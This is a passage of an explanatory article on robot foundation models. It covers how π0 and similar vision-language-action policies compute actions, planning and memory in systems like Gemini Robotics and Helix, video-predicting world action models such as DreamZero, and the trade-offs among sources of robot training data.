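In π0, the backbone receives no information from the action tokens, so it has to run only once per chunk, and every flow step reuses its results. On π0's consumer graphics card, encoding three images took 14 milliseconds, running the backbone took 32, and the ten passes through the action expert took 27 in total. Running the backbone at every flow step would have taken 320 milliseconds. Ai and colleagues have since reduced the number of flow steps to five for π0.7.

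Other companies divide the work differently. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a vision-language model runs ten times a second and passes its results to a separate action module that produces 120 actions a second. Google's first Gemini Robotics model ran its backbone in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot, with a total delay of about 250 milliseconds.

### Knowledge insulation

Connecting a new action expert to a trained backbone can damage the backbone. Training computes gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The expert's output depends on what it gets from the backbone, so its gradients also change the backbone's weights. Because the expert's weights start out random, these changes can overwrite what the backbone learned from the web early in training. When Driess and colleagues told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, the robot ignored the command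 and picked up a piece of trash.

The simplest way to protect the backbone is to freeze it and train only the expert. In the paper's tests, policies trained this way scored 0%. Training on web images and text doesn't require a model to represent the details that matter for controlling a gripper, and a frozen model can't learn them.

Their method, knowledge insulation, lets the backbone learn about robots from a different signal. The backbone trains to predict the demonstrated actions as FAST tokens, along with ordinary image-and-text tasks such as captioning. At the same time, the expert trains on the same actions by flow matching. It uses the backbone's results, but training treats them as fixed numbers, so the expert's gradients stop there. The total loss is the sum of two terms:

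$$L = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, o) \;+\; \big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o) - (a-\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $y_j$ are the text and FAST tokens. The first term changes only the backbone and the second only the expert. The attention rules also stop the expert from looking at the FAST tokens, which would otherwise give away the answer. On the robot the policy doesn't generate FAST tokens at all, so it keeps the speed of flow matching.

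The clearest gain was in training speed. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform similarly, while insulation made training only about 20% more compute-intensive. The insulated model also cleared the table in half the time taken by the FAST version of π0. It beat every alternative in a test of opening a kitchen drawer and putting the right objects inside, in rooms new to the robot. Many of the alternatives couldn't open the drawer. The results were less clear on DROID, a public benchmark of tabletop tasks, where the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09.

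It is harder to tell how much of this comes from stopping the gradients. When Driess and colleagues let the gradients through but kept the captioning and other web data, the model also followed instructions well in several tests, so stopping the gradients and keeping the web data seem to protect much of the same knowledge. Separate work does give some support for stopping the gradients. In *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, Zuo, An and colleagues (2026) blocked the same kind of gradients in a policy that predicts images as well as actions, and the policy performed better on altered versions of its simulated tasks.

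Freezing may also work better than the 0% result suggests. NVIDIA kept the vision-language model frozen while training GR00T N1.5 and reported that the robot followed instructions 93.3% of the time, up from 46.6% for N1. But it had also changed several other things, including the vision-language model itself, and it unfroze the top four layers in the next version. Insulation doesn't fully solve the problem either. Driess and colleagues say their model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because in the training data the scene alone is often enough to predict what the robot will do next.

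### Training without a vision-language model

Generalist avoids the problem by training its models from scratch. This fits its view that physical skills are easier to show than to describe. If that is right, a model trained on web text and images starts with few of them, as the plain vision-language model's failure at Physical Intelligence's everyday tasks also suggests. Training from scratch also lets a company design the whole network around fast control, because it has no pretrained part to protect.

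The disadvantage is that the company's own training data then has to teach the model what words mean and what objects look like. Black and colleagues found that π0 followed instructions much more accurately than a smaller model that didn't start from a vision-language model. However, the smaller model had 470 million parameters and π0 had 3.3 billion, so some of the gap may come from size. The researchers couldn't easily separate the effect of size from the effect of the starting model, because large models are hard to train on robot data alone without overfitting. Overfitting becomes less of a problem as a company collects more robot data, so Generalist's choice makes most sense for a company that expects to have a lot of it.

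### Moving while the model computes

π0 needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, and at 50 actions a second, a robot would perform almost four actions in that time. The robot can stop and wait for each chunk, as many early systems did. But pausing twice a second slows it down and makes its motion differ from the demonstrations, because the people who recorded them moved without these pauses.

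The alternative is to start computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. But by the time the new chunk is ready, its first few actions are for moments that have already passed, and the rest may follow a different plan. If the old chunk was taking the gripper over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two sends it into the obstacle.

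Black, Galliker and Levine solved this with real-time chunking, which makes the new chunk continue the old one. In their set-up, the computation and the network together took about six actions' worth of time. Suppose the robot starts a new computation after every 25 actions. The new chunk's 50 actions then fall into three groups:

- The robot will carry out the old chunk's next 6 actions before the new chunk is ready, so the algorithm fixes the first 6 actions to match them.
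- The following 19 overlap with actions that the old chunk had planned but the robot can still change. The algorithm pulls them towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less and less.
- The last 25 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the model generates them freely.

The method resembles inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph to match the rest. At each flow step, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk as $x_t + (1-t)v$, measures how far this estimate is from the old chunk where the two overlap, and adjusts the velocity $v$ to reduce the difference. The method works on existing flow-matching policies without retraining.

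Researchers tested real-time chunking on six real tasks, including plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match, over 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. When they added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, real-time chunking completed tasks just as quickly, while the robot that stopped and waited got slower as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much at the longer delays that the robot's protective stop cut in. Smoother motion seems to have helped with accuracy too, since real-time chunking scored clearly higher in the match task, where the robot couldn't try again after a mistake.

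However, these corrections raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved this work into training. The model receives the first few actions of a demonstrated chunk without noise and learns to generate the rest. The number of given actions varies randomly to imitate different delays. On the robot, the given actions come from the old chunk. This reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, with similar results at building boxes and making espresso. In simulation, it did better than the original method at longer delays. But it can't gently pull later actions towards the old plan, and developers have to guess the likely delays before training. π0.7 uses the training-time version.

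Both methods keep the movement smooth, but the robot still acts on old images. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it carries out ten actions before a new image can affect its movement. If a shirt slips out of the gripper during that time, the arm keeps moving as if the gripper still held the shirt.

In October 2026, Zuo and colleagues shortened the computation by starting from the robot's most recent actions plus a little noise, instead of pure noise. The network then only has to learn how the next movement differs from the last one, which let them generate a chunk in one step. In the obstacle example, one step from pure noise hits the obstacle, but if the arm is already swinging left, its recent actions show which way to go. If the recent actions don't show a direction, a single step could still produce a movement between the two options.

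Their method made π0.5, the model that followed π0, 1.54 times faster. The speed-up is limited because the backbone still has to process the images and the instruction. On π0's timings, cutting ten expert passes to one would reduce the time from 73 milliseconds to about 49, also a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The training gains were larger, although they were measured on LIBERO's simulated tasks. After one pass through the data, the modified π0.5 did better than the original did after five.

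### How this differs from next-token prediction

Language models and flow-matching policies both have to produce one of several good continuations. A language model generates one token at a time and doesn't revise earlier tokens, whereas a flow-matching policy revises a whole chunk of actions at every generation step. This lets the end of a movement influence its beginning, which is useful when reaching for a cup, because the right first action depends on where the hand has to finish.

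A language model can use more computation on a harder question by writing out more reasoning before it answers. But π0.7's action expert takes five steps to produce each chunk of actions, however hard the task is, so any extra reasoning has to happen in another part of the system.

A language model can also calculate the exact probability of any text it might produce. Flow matching makes it easy to generate an action but hard to calculate how probable that action was. Ai and colleagues note that the flow-matching training objective only approximates a lower bound on this probability. This is a practical problem for reinforcement learning, because many standard methods work by making good outputs more probable and bad ones less so.

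Next-token prediction is still part of these systems. π0.7's backbone, for example, learns from FAST tokens the way a language model learns from text. Companies can therefore adopt better vision-language models when they appear, as Physical Intelligence did when it moved from a 3-billion-parameter model in π0 to Gemma 3 in π0.7. But the most powerful vision-language models have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, too many to run several times a second on the kind of graphics card used to control π0's robots.

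## Planning ahead in words and in predicted images

The largest vision-language models are too slow to control a robot's arms directly, because the arms need a new command every fiftieth of a second. But the models are fast enough to choose the robot's next step, which in a kitchen might change only every few seconds. Many robot systems therefore have two levels. Based on the scene, a slow model picks a subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and a fast policy works out the movements.

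### One kitchen task

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, describe a two-level system from Physical Intelligence that can clean up a kitchen. Suppose the robot has already put a plate away and a bowl is still on the counter. The work then goes like this:

1. The slow model takes in the current camera images, the instruction "clean up the kitchen" and a short note about what has happened so far. It outputs the subtask "pick up the bowl".
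2. The fast policy takes in that subtask and the latest images, and computes one chunk of arm movements after another.
3. When the images show the bowl in the gripper, the slow model adds this to the note and outputs the next subtask, "place the bowl in the cabinet".
4. If the gripper closes on nothing instead, the note stays the same and the slow model outputs "pick up the bowl" again.

In the notation for policies, the two levels are

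$$\pi_{\text{slow}}(\text{subtask},\ \text{new note} \mid \text{images},\ \text{old note},\ \text{instruction}),$$

$$\pi_{\text{fast}}(\text{actions} \mid \text{recent images},\ \text{subtask},\ \text{instruction}).$$

The fast policy never receives the note. It only has to pick up a bowl, which it can learn to do from recordings of many different tasks.

Text is a convenient link between the levels because a person can read and change the plan. Some systems, such as GR00T N1, pass on internal numbers instead, a design that Kadam and Parsa call a dual system. These numbers can carry details that are hard to put into words, but a person can't replace them with a spoken instruction. π0.5 uses one network for both levels. It writes the subtask as text, then computes the actions.

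### Gemini Robotics and Helix

Google uses separate models for planning and movement. In Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task and a vision-language-action model controls the robot's movements. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which means reasoning about physical spaces and tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the two models together can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Version 2.5 also uses separate models for planning and movement.

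*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers register the action model as a tool, which ER 2 then calls much as a chatbot calls a web search. The tool can also be ordinary software. In one demonstration, ER 2 called the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, to fetch a snack. ER 2 keeps processing video and plans the next step while the robot is still moving, so the robot doesn't need to stop and wait for a plan.

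The planner also has to detect when a step is finished. In one of Google's tests, ER 2 chose which of five levels of progress a task had reached, and it was right 57.4% of the time. In another, it had to find the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A one-second error hardly matters when checking that a drawer is shut, but a cup can overflow in that time, so the fast policy should probably control when to stop pouring.

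Google says ER 2 responds in under a second but doesn't give a fixed rate. The action model in the first version of Gemini Robotics sent the robot 50 commands a second.

Figure publishes more rates for Helix, the model that runs its humanoids. In the original 2025 version, according to The Decoder, a slow model called System 2, with 7 billion parameters, ran seven to nine times a second, and a fast one called System 1, with 80 million, ran 200 times a second. Helix 02 kept System 1 at the same rate and extended it to the whole body. It also added System 0, which runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that System 0 has 10 million parameters, learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A robot arm bolted to a table has less need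 for such a level because it can't fall over.

Figure showed Helix 02 working at a dishwasher for four minutes. In that time, it performed 61 actions and closed a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. The company didn't say how many attempts this took or how often the robot failed. It was unclear whether the robot could do this in a different kitchen. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Helix 02 relied on data from the places where the robot later worked.

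### Remembering what has already happened

A chatbot can usually keep a whole conversation in its input. A robot that saved one image a second from each of four cameras would have 3,600 images after 15 minutes, far too many to process several times a second. Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM) therefore keeps the recent past as compressed video and everything older as text.

During pretraining, the video memory covers six moments, each a second apart. With further training, it can cover 18 frames over 54 seconds. The vision encoder cuts each image into small patches, and in every fourth layer each patch can also use information from the same patch in earlier frames. The encoder then discards the old frames, so the backbone receives no more tokens than it would for a single moment. Comparing every patch with every other across $K$ frames of $n$ patches would take work that grows as $n^2K^2$.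 Handling space and time separately reduces this to $Kn^2 + nK^2$. For six frames of 1,000 patches, that means about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million.

The text memory is a note that the slow model writes. To create training examples, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the list of subtasks from each recording, marked which ones had succeeded, and asked it to keep only what would matter later. After the robot has put away a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl, the slow model only needs to write that there are three bowls in the top right cabinet.

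The researchers also tried keeping a list of all past subtasks, which worked much worse. Robots often have to repeat a step, which people recording demonstrations rarely do. A list with "pick up bowl" four times in a row is unlike anything in the training data, so the slow model makes worse decisions.

They tested MEM on two kinds of kitchen task that need up to 15 minutes of memory. In one, the robot fetched all the ingredients and cookware for a recipe from cabinets, drawers and the fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen, and had to close everything afterwards. In the other, it put food away, wiped the counters and washed the dishes with soap. π0.6, the model they started from, did poorly on both, and adding the two kinds of memory raised its success rate considerably. Each result comes from only ten attempts per recipe or task.

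The robot needed both memories. Without the video, it lost track of how long it had been wiping a surface or washing a plate, and sometimes never moved on. It needed the text to keep a record of which recipe steps it had finished and which doors it still had to close.

Memory also helped with short tasks. When chopsticks lay on a table of unfamiliar height, the robot often missed them. The researchers trained two policies on the same human corrections, one with video memory and one without. The policy with video memory learned to change its grasp height after a miss, while the other kept making the same mistake. The video is important because the text note leaves out failed attempts. A failure from several minutes ago may therefore be missing from both memories, and neither memory lasts beyond the current task.

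### Aiming for a picture

The subtask "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so π0.7 can also receive images of how the scene should look from the front and wrist cameras at the end of the subtask. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates these images. Physical Intelligence built that model from BAGEL, an existing model for generating and editing images.

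The image model trains on robot recordings that people have divided into subtasks. It receives the camera images from one moment and the text of the subtask, and learns to generate the images that the cameras recorded when the subtask ended. The policy still learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions, but some of its training examples include images of the near future. This makes the problem easier, since the policy only has to find movements that lead from the current images to the future ones. Ai and colleagues found that training with future images was so much faster that they included them in only a quarter of the examples. The policy can also work without them. Some of the future images used in training came from the image model instead of real recordings, which prepares the policy for generated images that are slightly wrong.

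On the robot, the image model generates a new set of pictures when the subtask changes, or after four seconds if the subtask stays the same. The policy keeps acting on the previous set until the new one is ready, so at 50 actions a second it may carry out 200 or more actions while aiming for the same pictures.

The pictures made the biggest difference when an instruction went against patterns in the training data. The recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way, and π0.7 needed the pictures to do the reverse. They also helped with unusual requests, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and with folding shirts on the large UR5e arms, for which there were no folding demonstrations. For short new tasks, such as scooping rice or wiping headphones, π0.7 did about as well with words alone.

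This suggests that the pictures mainly help the policy interpret instructions. The image model has learned from the web what the results of many requests should look like, and a policy can follow a picture of food in the fridge even if its own training data only shows food being taken out. Shirt folding may be different, because Ai and colleagues think the pictures also showed the policy which grasps would suit the larger arms.

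### Predicting video and actions together

A world model predicts how a scene will change. π0.7's image model is a simple world model because it predicts only how the scene will look at the end of a subtask. A world action model predicts both a video of the next moments and the robot's actions.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe one from NVIDIA called DreamZero. It starts from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that turns an image and a text description into video. The idea is to split the prediction into two parts:

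$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video}).$$

The video model can already do much of the first part, predicting a video of the task being done. The second part is working out which movements would produce that video. DreamZero learns both in a single network through flow matching. Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds and consists of 48 actions and video at five frames a second. Once the robot has moved, the system replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, so errors in the video don't build up from one prediction to the next.

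The main argument for this design is that internet video shows how objects move and change. Vision-language models learn mostly from still images and text, which can teach a model what a shoelace is but not how a knot comes undone when someone pulls on one end. A video model trains on many clips of such events before it trains on any robot data.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero to control a two-armed AgiBot robot, using about 500 hours of varied recordings from 22 places. They compared it with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which had been trained on thousands of hours of robot data and then on the same 500 hours. They ran a similar comparison on a single Franka arm, using the public DROID dataset. All the tests used new places and new objects or new types of task.

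| Test | Measure | DreamZero | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | Task progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | Task progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, new tasks | Task progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, new tasks | Complete success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Task progress gives credit for partly finished tasks, so these numbers make the robots look more capable than counting only complete successes would. On the Franka arm, each model had 40 attempts at new tasks, so DreamZero's 22.5% means nine successes, compared with five for GR00T N1.6 and three for π0.5. The AgiBot results are more convincing because the gap is larger and each model had 80 attempts. After all the models trained further on recordings of a particular job, DreamZero did about as well as the others at folding shirts and clearing tables, and better at packing fruit. Its advantage seems greatest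 when there are few demonstrations of the task.

The most obvious problem with predicting images is the amount of computing it takes. On a single graphics processor, a straightforward version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. The engineers reduced this to 150 milliseconds by using two processors, reusing earlier results, storing numbers less precisely and cutting 16 generation steps to one. Using a single step normally hurts performance. In a table-clearing test, progress fell from 83% with four steps to 52% with one. Extra training to choose actions while the video was still mostly noise raised one-step progress to 74%. Even so, DreamZero needs two GB200 data-centre chips to make about seven predictions a second, while π0 runs on one consumer graphics card.

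The other problem is that a realistic video can still be wrong. Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video, and the arms then accurately carried out the bad plan. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video models should directly produce better robots, and their results on model size support this. On simple tasks, such as picking up fruit, the 14-billion-parameter version made 50% progress and a 5-billion-parameter version only 21%, partly because the smaller one more often predicted things that couldn't happen. DreamZero also has only about six seconds of memory, so long tasks would need a separate planner or a much longer memory. It isn't suited to work that needs sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

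Robots may not need to generate video while they work. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, discusses a model called Fast-WAM that learns to predict video during training but skips this step when controlling a robot. If such models keep most of the benefit, then world action models do well mainly because of what the network learns from video prediction, and looking ahead during the task matters less. Li Auto's own model plans in both words and pictures. It predicts the next subtask as text, then generates future images, depth and motion along with the actions.

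The Chinese online retailer JD also avoids generating video on the robot. In *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), JD first trains a network to compare two moments in a recording and compress the change between them into 32 numbers. This also works on videos of people, which contain no robot commands. JD then trains a world model to predict how the scene will change, given those numbers. The robot's policy chooses actions using the internal features of both the world model and a vision-language model. It succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on six real tasks, compared with 66.2% for π0.5. But a version trained on 5,000 hours of data instead of 20,000 succeeded in only 57.6%, so JD's lead may come as much from the amount of data as from the world model.

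Other world models work in the opposite direction, predicting the result of a proposed action so the robot can compare several options before it moves. Comparing options takes time, which makes fast control difficult. Companies can also use world models without running them on the robot. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamGen, which generates videos as extra training data. These videos helped a humanoid learn 22 new behaviours, although people had recorded demonstrations of only one task. A world model could also test policies in a simulated scene, but according to the survey, the results still need to be checked against those from real robots.

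### Would a better language model be enough?

If poor planning were the main thing holding robots back, robots would improve almost automatically as language models improved. Researchers can test whether planning is the main problem by replacing one level of the system with a person.

Ai and colleagues had a person take the planner's place when they wanted π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task with no demonstrations in the robot data. Asking for the whole task at once would not have worked, but the robot could do it when the person gave instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". π0.5 and π0.6 performed very poorly even with a person planning for them, so their main problem was following the instructions and making the movements. The researchers then trained a planner on the recorded instructions, and on five tasks it roughly matched the person.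 Most of the remaining failures on those tasks therefore probably came from the movements. The planner had learned from instructions for the same tasks, so this doesn't show that it could handle every kitchen job.

Google did the reverse and had a person control the robot while the model planned. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, both in this test and when an action model controlled the robot. The older planner must therefore have been making mistakes unrelated to movement, some of which ER 2 avoided.

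Ye and colleagues tested whether a larger vision-language model would improve the movements themselves. They trained policies of 5 and 14 billion parameters, built from larger vision-language models, on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. Both made 0% progress on the simple tasks, often hovering near an object without touching it. Neither policy had earlier robot training, and knowing more about images and text didn't make up for a lack of physical experience. Larger models may still help under other conditions.

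Helix 2.5 also suggests that a robot can do chores such as picking up toys, folding towels and making beds without a pretrained language model. Its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model, but Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical policy without this pretraining. However, these chores require little planning, and Figure did not compare Helix 2.5 with a policy that started from a vision-language model.

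A better planner can still compensate for poor movements by detecting failures and having the robot try again. Suppose a task has 61 steps, as in Helix 02's demonstration, and each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others. Even with a perfect plan, the robot would finish the task only about 0.2% of the time. If the planner detected every failure and had the robot retry once with the same movements, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole task 54% of the time.

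Retrying only works if the second attempt has a fair chance of success. More attempts would not have helped the policy without memory pick up the chopsticks, because it missed them in the same way each time. A planner also can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping and breaking a glass.

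## Where the training data comes from

Robot models learn physical skills mainly from recordings of physical work, which are much scarcer than text. Meta's Llama 3, a language model from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 90,000 years to read it all. By April 2026, the robotics company Generalist had over half a million hours of recorded physical work, or about 57 years of continuous recording.

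In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset at the time held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect, so collecting 100,000 years of data at that rate would take about 100,000 years. Collection has sped up a lot since then. By July 2026, the Chinese company Robbyant alone had gathered about ten years of robot data, according to *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

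An hour of movement contains more data than an hour of reading, though. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens. An hour of two-armed shirt folding produces video and 2.5 million joint and gripper positions, which FAST compresses to about 190,000 tokens. Counted in tokens, the gap between Llama 3 and Generalist is therefore closer to 160-fold than 1,600-fold.

Tokens are not a fair measure either, because the thousandth recording of a folded shirt adds much less than the thousandth book. A robot model that starts from a vision-language model can already recognize a shirt, though, so it doesn't have to learn this from robot data. The gap shows how little robot data there is, but it can't be used to predict when there will be enough, because nobody knows how many hours a general-purpose robot would need.

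### Trade-offs between the sources

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates four sources of robot data on three criteria, based on the company's judgement rather than measurements. Hardware proximity is how closely the data resembles what the working robot will sense and do, diversity is the range of tasks, scenes and behaviours in the data, and scalability is how cheaply a company can collect more.

| Source | Hardware proximity | Diversity | Scalability |
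|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

No source does well on all three criteria, so Skild thinks relying on just one is short-sighted and collects data from all four sources itself. It spends three dollars on checking data quality for every dollar it spends on collection.

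### Teleoperation

Teleoperation records the same kind of camera images and joint commands that the policy will later use, but the operator loses most of their sense of touch. Generalist argues that missing force feedback, delays and a poor view make people slower and less fluid when they work through a robot, and a policy that imitates them learns to be slow too.

It is also expensive. *Take Ten-Thousand*, Chen's essay on China's robot-data industry, reports that the equipment could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set (100,000 yuan is about $14,000). Operators often suffered from fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive movements. Each operator and robot can produce at most one hour of data per hour, and much of it may be unusable. Wu and colleagues kept 50,000 of Robbyant's 90,000 hours from 20 types of robot. They threw out jerky recordings and those in which the robot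 hardly moved for more than 95% of the time. To find faulty joint readings, they overlaid the video with a drawing of the robot in the pose the readings implied, and people looked for mismatches.

Physical Intelligence built its early models largely on this kind of data. China's government is also investing in robot data, with 40 state-owned collection centres by the end of 2025.

### Robots that are already working

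Goldberg prefers data from robots that do paid work. This data is as close to the hardware as teleoperation data, and customers cover much of the cost of collecting it. Parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, together recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps remotely.

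This data lacks variety, because the task and the surroundings hardly change even though the parcels differ. A company also needs a robot good enough to sell before customers can generate any data, but it needs data to build that robot. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs, making the robots reliable by combining learned models with conventional engineering, and then moving on to related skills. Ambi, for example, went from sorting packages to stacking them. Physical Intelligence gets similar data from partners such as Weave.

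### Simulation

A simulator can record everything, including contact forces that no camera shows. It can also run many virtual robots at once, which makes it useful for practice by trial and error. According to Goldberg, simulated data works well for teaching robots to fly, walk and even do backflips.

Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. Contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface, which are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a simulation that looks right can still teach the wrong movement.

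Skild's low rating for diversity probably reflects how much work it takes to build every virtual object and room. Google's use of Gemini 4 Argon to generate simulations from camera data could save much of that work, but adding more varied virtual kitchens doesn't make the simulated friction more accurate.

### Grippers that people hold or wear

A person can also do a task directly while holding a robot's gripper. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a two-fingered gripper that tracks its own movement. The person can feel contact through the handle. The recording contains the gripper's path but not the joint angles a robot's arm would need to follow it, and some paths that are easy for a person may be out of the robot's reach. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds that such devices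 make it difficult to work naturally.

Generalist has committed most heavily to this approach. Its half-million hours of data come from low-cost devices worn by people doing millions of activities, and its pretraining includes no robot data. The company uses robot data only when it trains the model for a particular job, which takes about an hour of such data.

The company's tests suggest that robots can learn from such recordings. GEN-0, its first model, succeeded in an average of 64% of attempts at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 19% for a version without pretraining. Generalist chose the tasks, but that alone can't easily explain so large a difference.

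### First-person video

The cheapest way to record physical work is to put a camera on someone's head. Researchers call the result egocentric data. It shows people doing all kinds of tasks in real homes and factories, but contains no robot actions, so software has to reconstruct them. Wu and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. One program works out how the camera moved through the room.
2. Another estimates the pose of each hand relative to the camera.
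3. Combining the two gives the path of each hand through the room, which the model then learns to predict from the images.

The researchers started with about 20,000 hours of video and kept about 10,000. They removed videos in which other people's hands were prominent, the wearer's hands were rarely visible, or the reconstructed hands jumped about or moved in physically impossible ways. Even a perfect reconstruction would lack the forces the person applied and felt.

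Many companies are investing in this source. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that NVIDIA used over 400,000 hours of it for GR00T 2, and that JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. Figure pays members of the public to film their chores through its Index app, which had received 37.5 million videos by October 2026. Interest extends beyond robot makers. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up that recruits gig workers to film physical work, says its customers include three frontier AI labs.

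### Testing whether robots can learn from human video

In December 2025, Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech published an experiment on how much a robot gains from such video. They used four tasks that π0.5 could partly do and, for each one, recorded people demonstrating something that the robot data for that task didn't cover. The videos for two tasks, tidying a spice rack and tidying a dresser, showed an unfamiliar home. The videos for the third, clearing a table, showed new kinds of objects. For the fourth, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, and the human videos added a rule for sorting them by colour.

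The demonstrators wore one camera on the head and one on each wrist. They recorded five hours for the eggs and three for each of the other tasks. The researchers treated the person as another type of robot and used the palm and two fingers to define where its "gripper" was. They didn't estimate when the hand opened and closed, so the model could learn that only from robot data. Fine-tuning used an even mix of the human videos and robot data from the most similar task.

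| Task | Measure | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | Success rate | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | Success rate | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Task score | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting accuracy | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes this as roughly a twofold improvement, which fits the two tidying tasks much better than the table task.

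The researchers then repeated the experiment with models that had less varied pretraining. They used the same human videos and changed only how many of the available combinations of scene and task the robot pretraining included. With none or a quarter of the combinations, the human videos didn't help. With half, they still didn't help on the dresser task and may have made performance worse. With three-quarters or all, the gains were clear, and adding data from other types of robot increased them further. In the egg task, more varied pretraining eventually stopped helping the model trained without human videos, but kept helping the model trained with them.

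The models' internal representations suggest why. After little or no pretraining, a model represented human and robot recordings in completely separate ways. With more varied pretraining, the two sets of representations increasingly overlapped, although the model was not trained to match them. After seeing many scenes and robots, it may have learned to represent what is happening to the objects more than whether a human or a robot is moving them.

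So human video seems to supplement robot data more than replace it. For the eggs and the dresser, it worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For clearing the table, it scored 25%, compared with 65% for the target robot's data. About seven hours of data from a different type of robot also fell short of the target robot's data on that task, so human video seems to be about as useful as data from another type of robot.

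The experiment is weaker evidence on whether video can teach new hand skills, because the robot already knew how to pick up an egg and the people showed it where to put it. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the hand movements themselves. The researchers trained models on a fixed amount of robot data and increasing amounts of human video, up to about 1,850 hours. Models trained on all of the video made errors about a fifth smaller than those trained on 1% of it when predicting where a real robot's wrists would move. The errors for wrist rotation and fingertip poses did not fall consistently, which the researchers suggest is because human and robot hands differ too much and finger tracking is too inaccurate. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose by about six percentage points, but with 240 attempts per model, a difference of that size could be chance.

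### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks more video won't solve this problem. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises Figure and Tesla for trying to teach robots dexterity by showing them videos of people. He argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded because engineers already had good ways to record and transmit sound and pictures, which kept the information people need to understand a sentence or a scene. He says no comparable technology exists for recording and replaying touch, so a company that collects only video is collecting the wrong data.

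A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table and took four times as long.

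But she did light the match, slowly, using her sight and the forces she could still feel in her muscles. This suggests that fingertip touch makes people fast and reliable, but that some delicate tasks are possible without it. Robots without touch sensors have since provided similar evidence. Brooks's essay cites Holson's household challenges, and Physical Intelligence later used such robots to complete most of them. But these robots had simple grippers and often failed, so Brooks could still be right about human-like hands and about the reliability that factories need.

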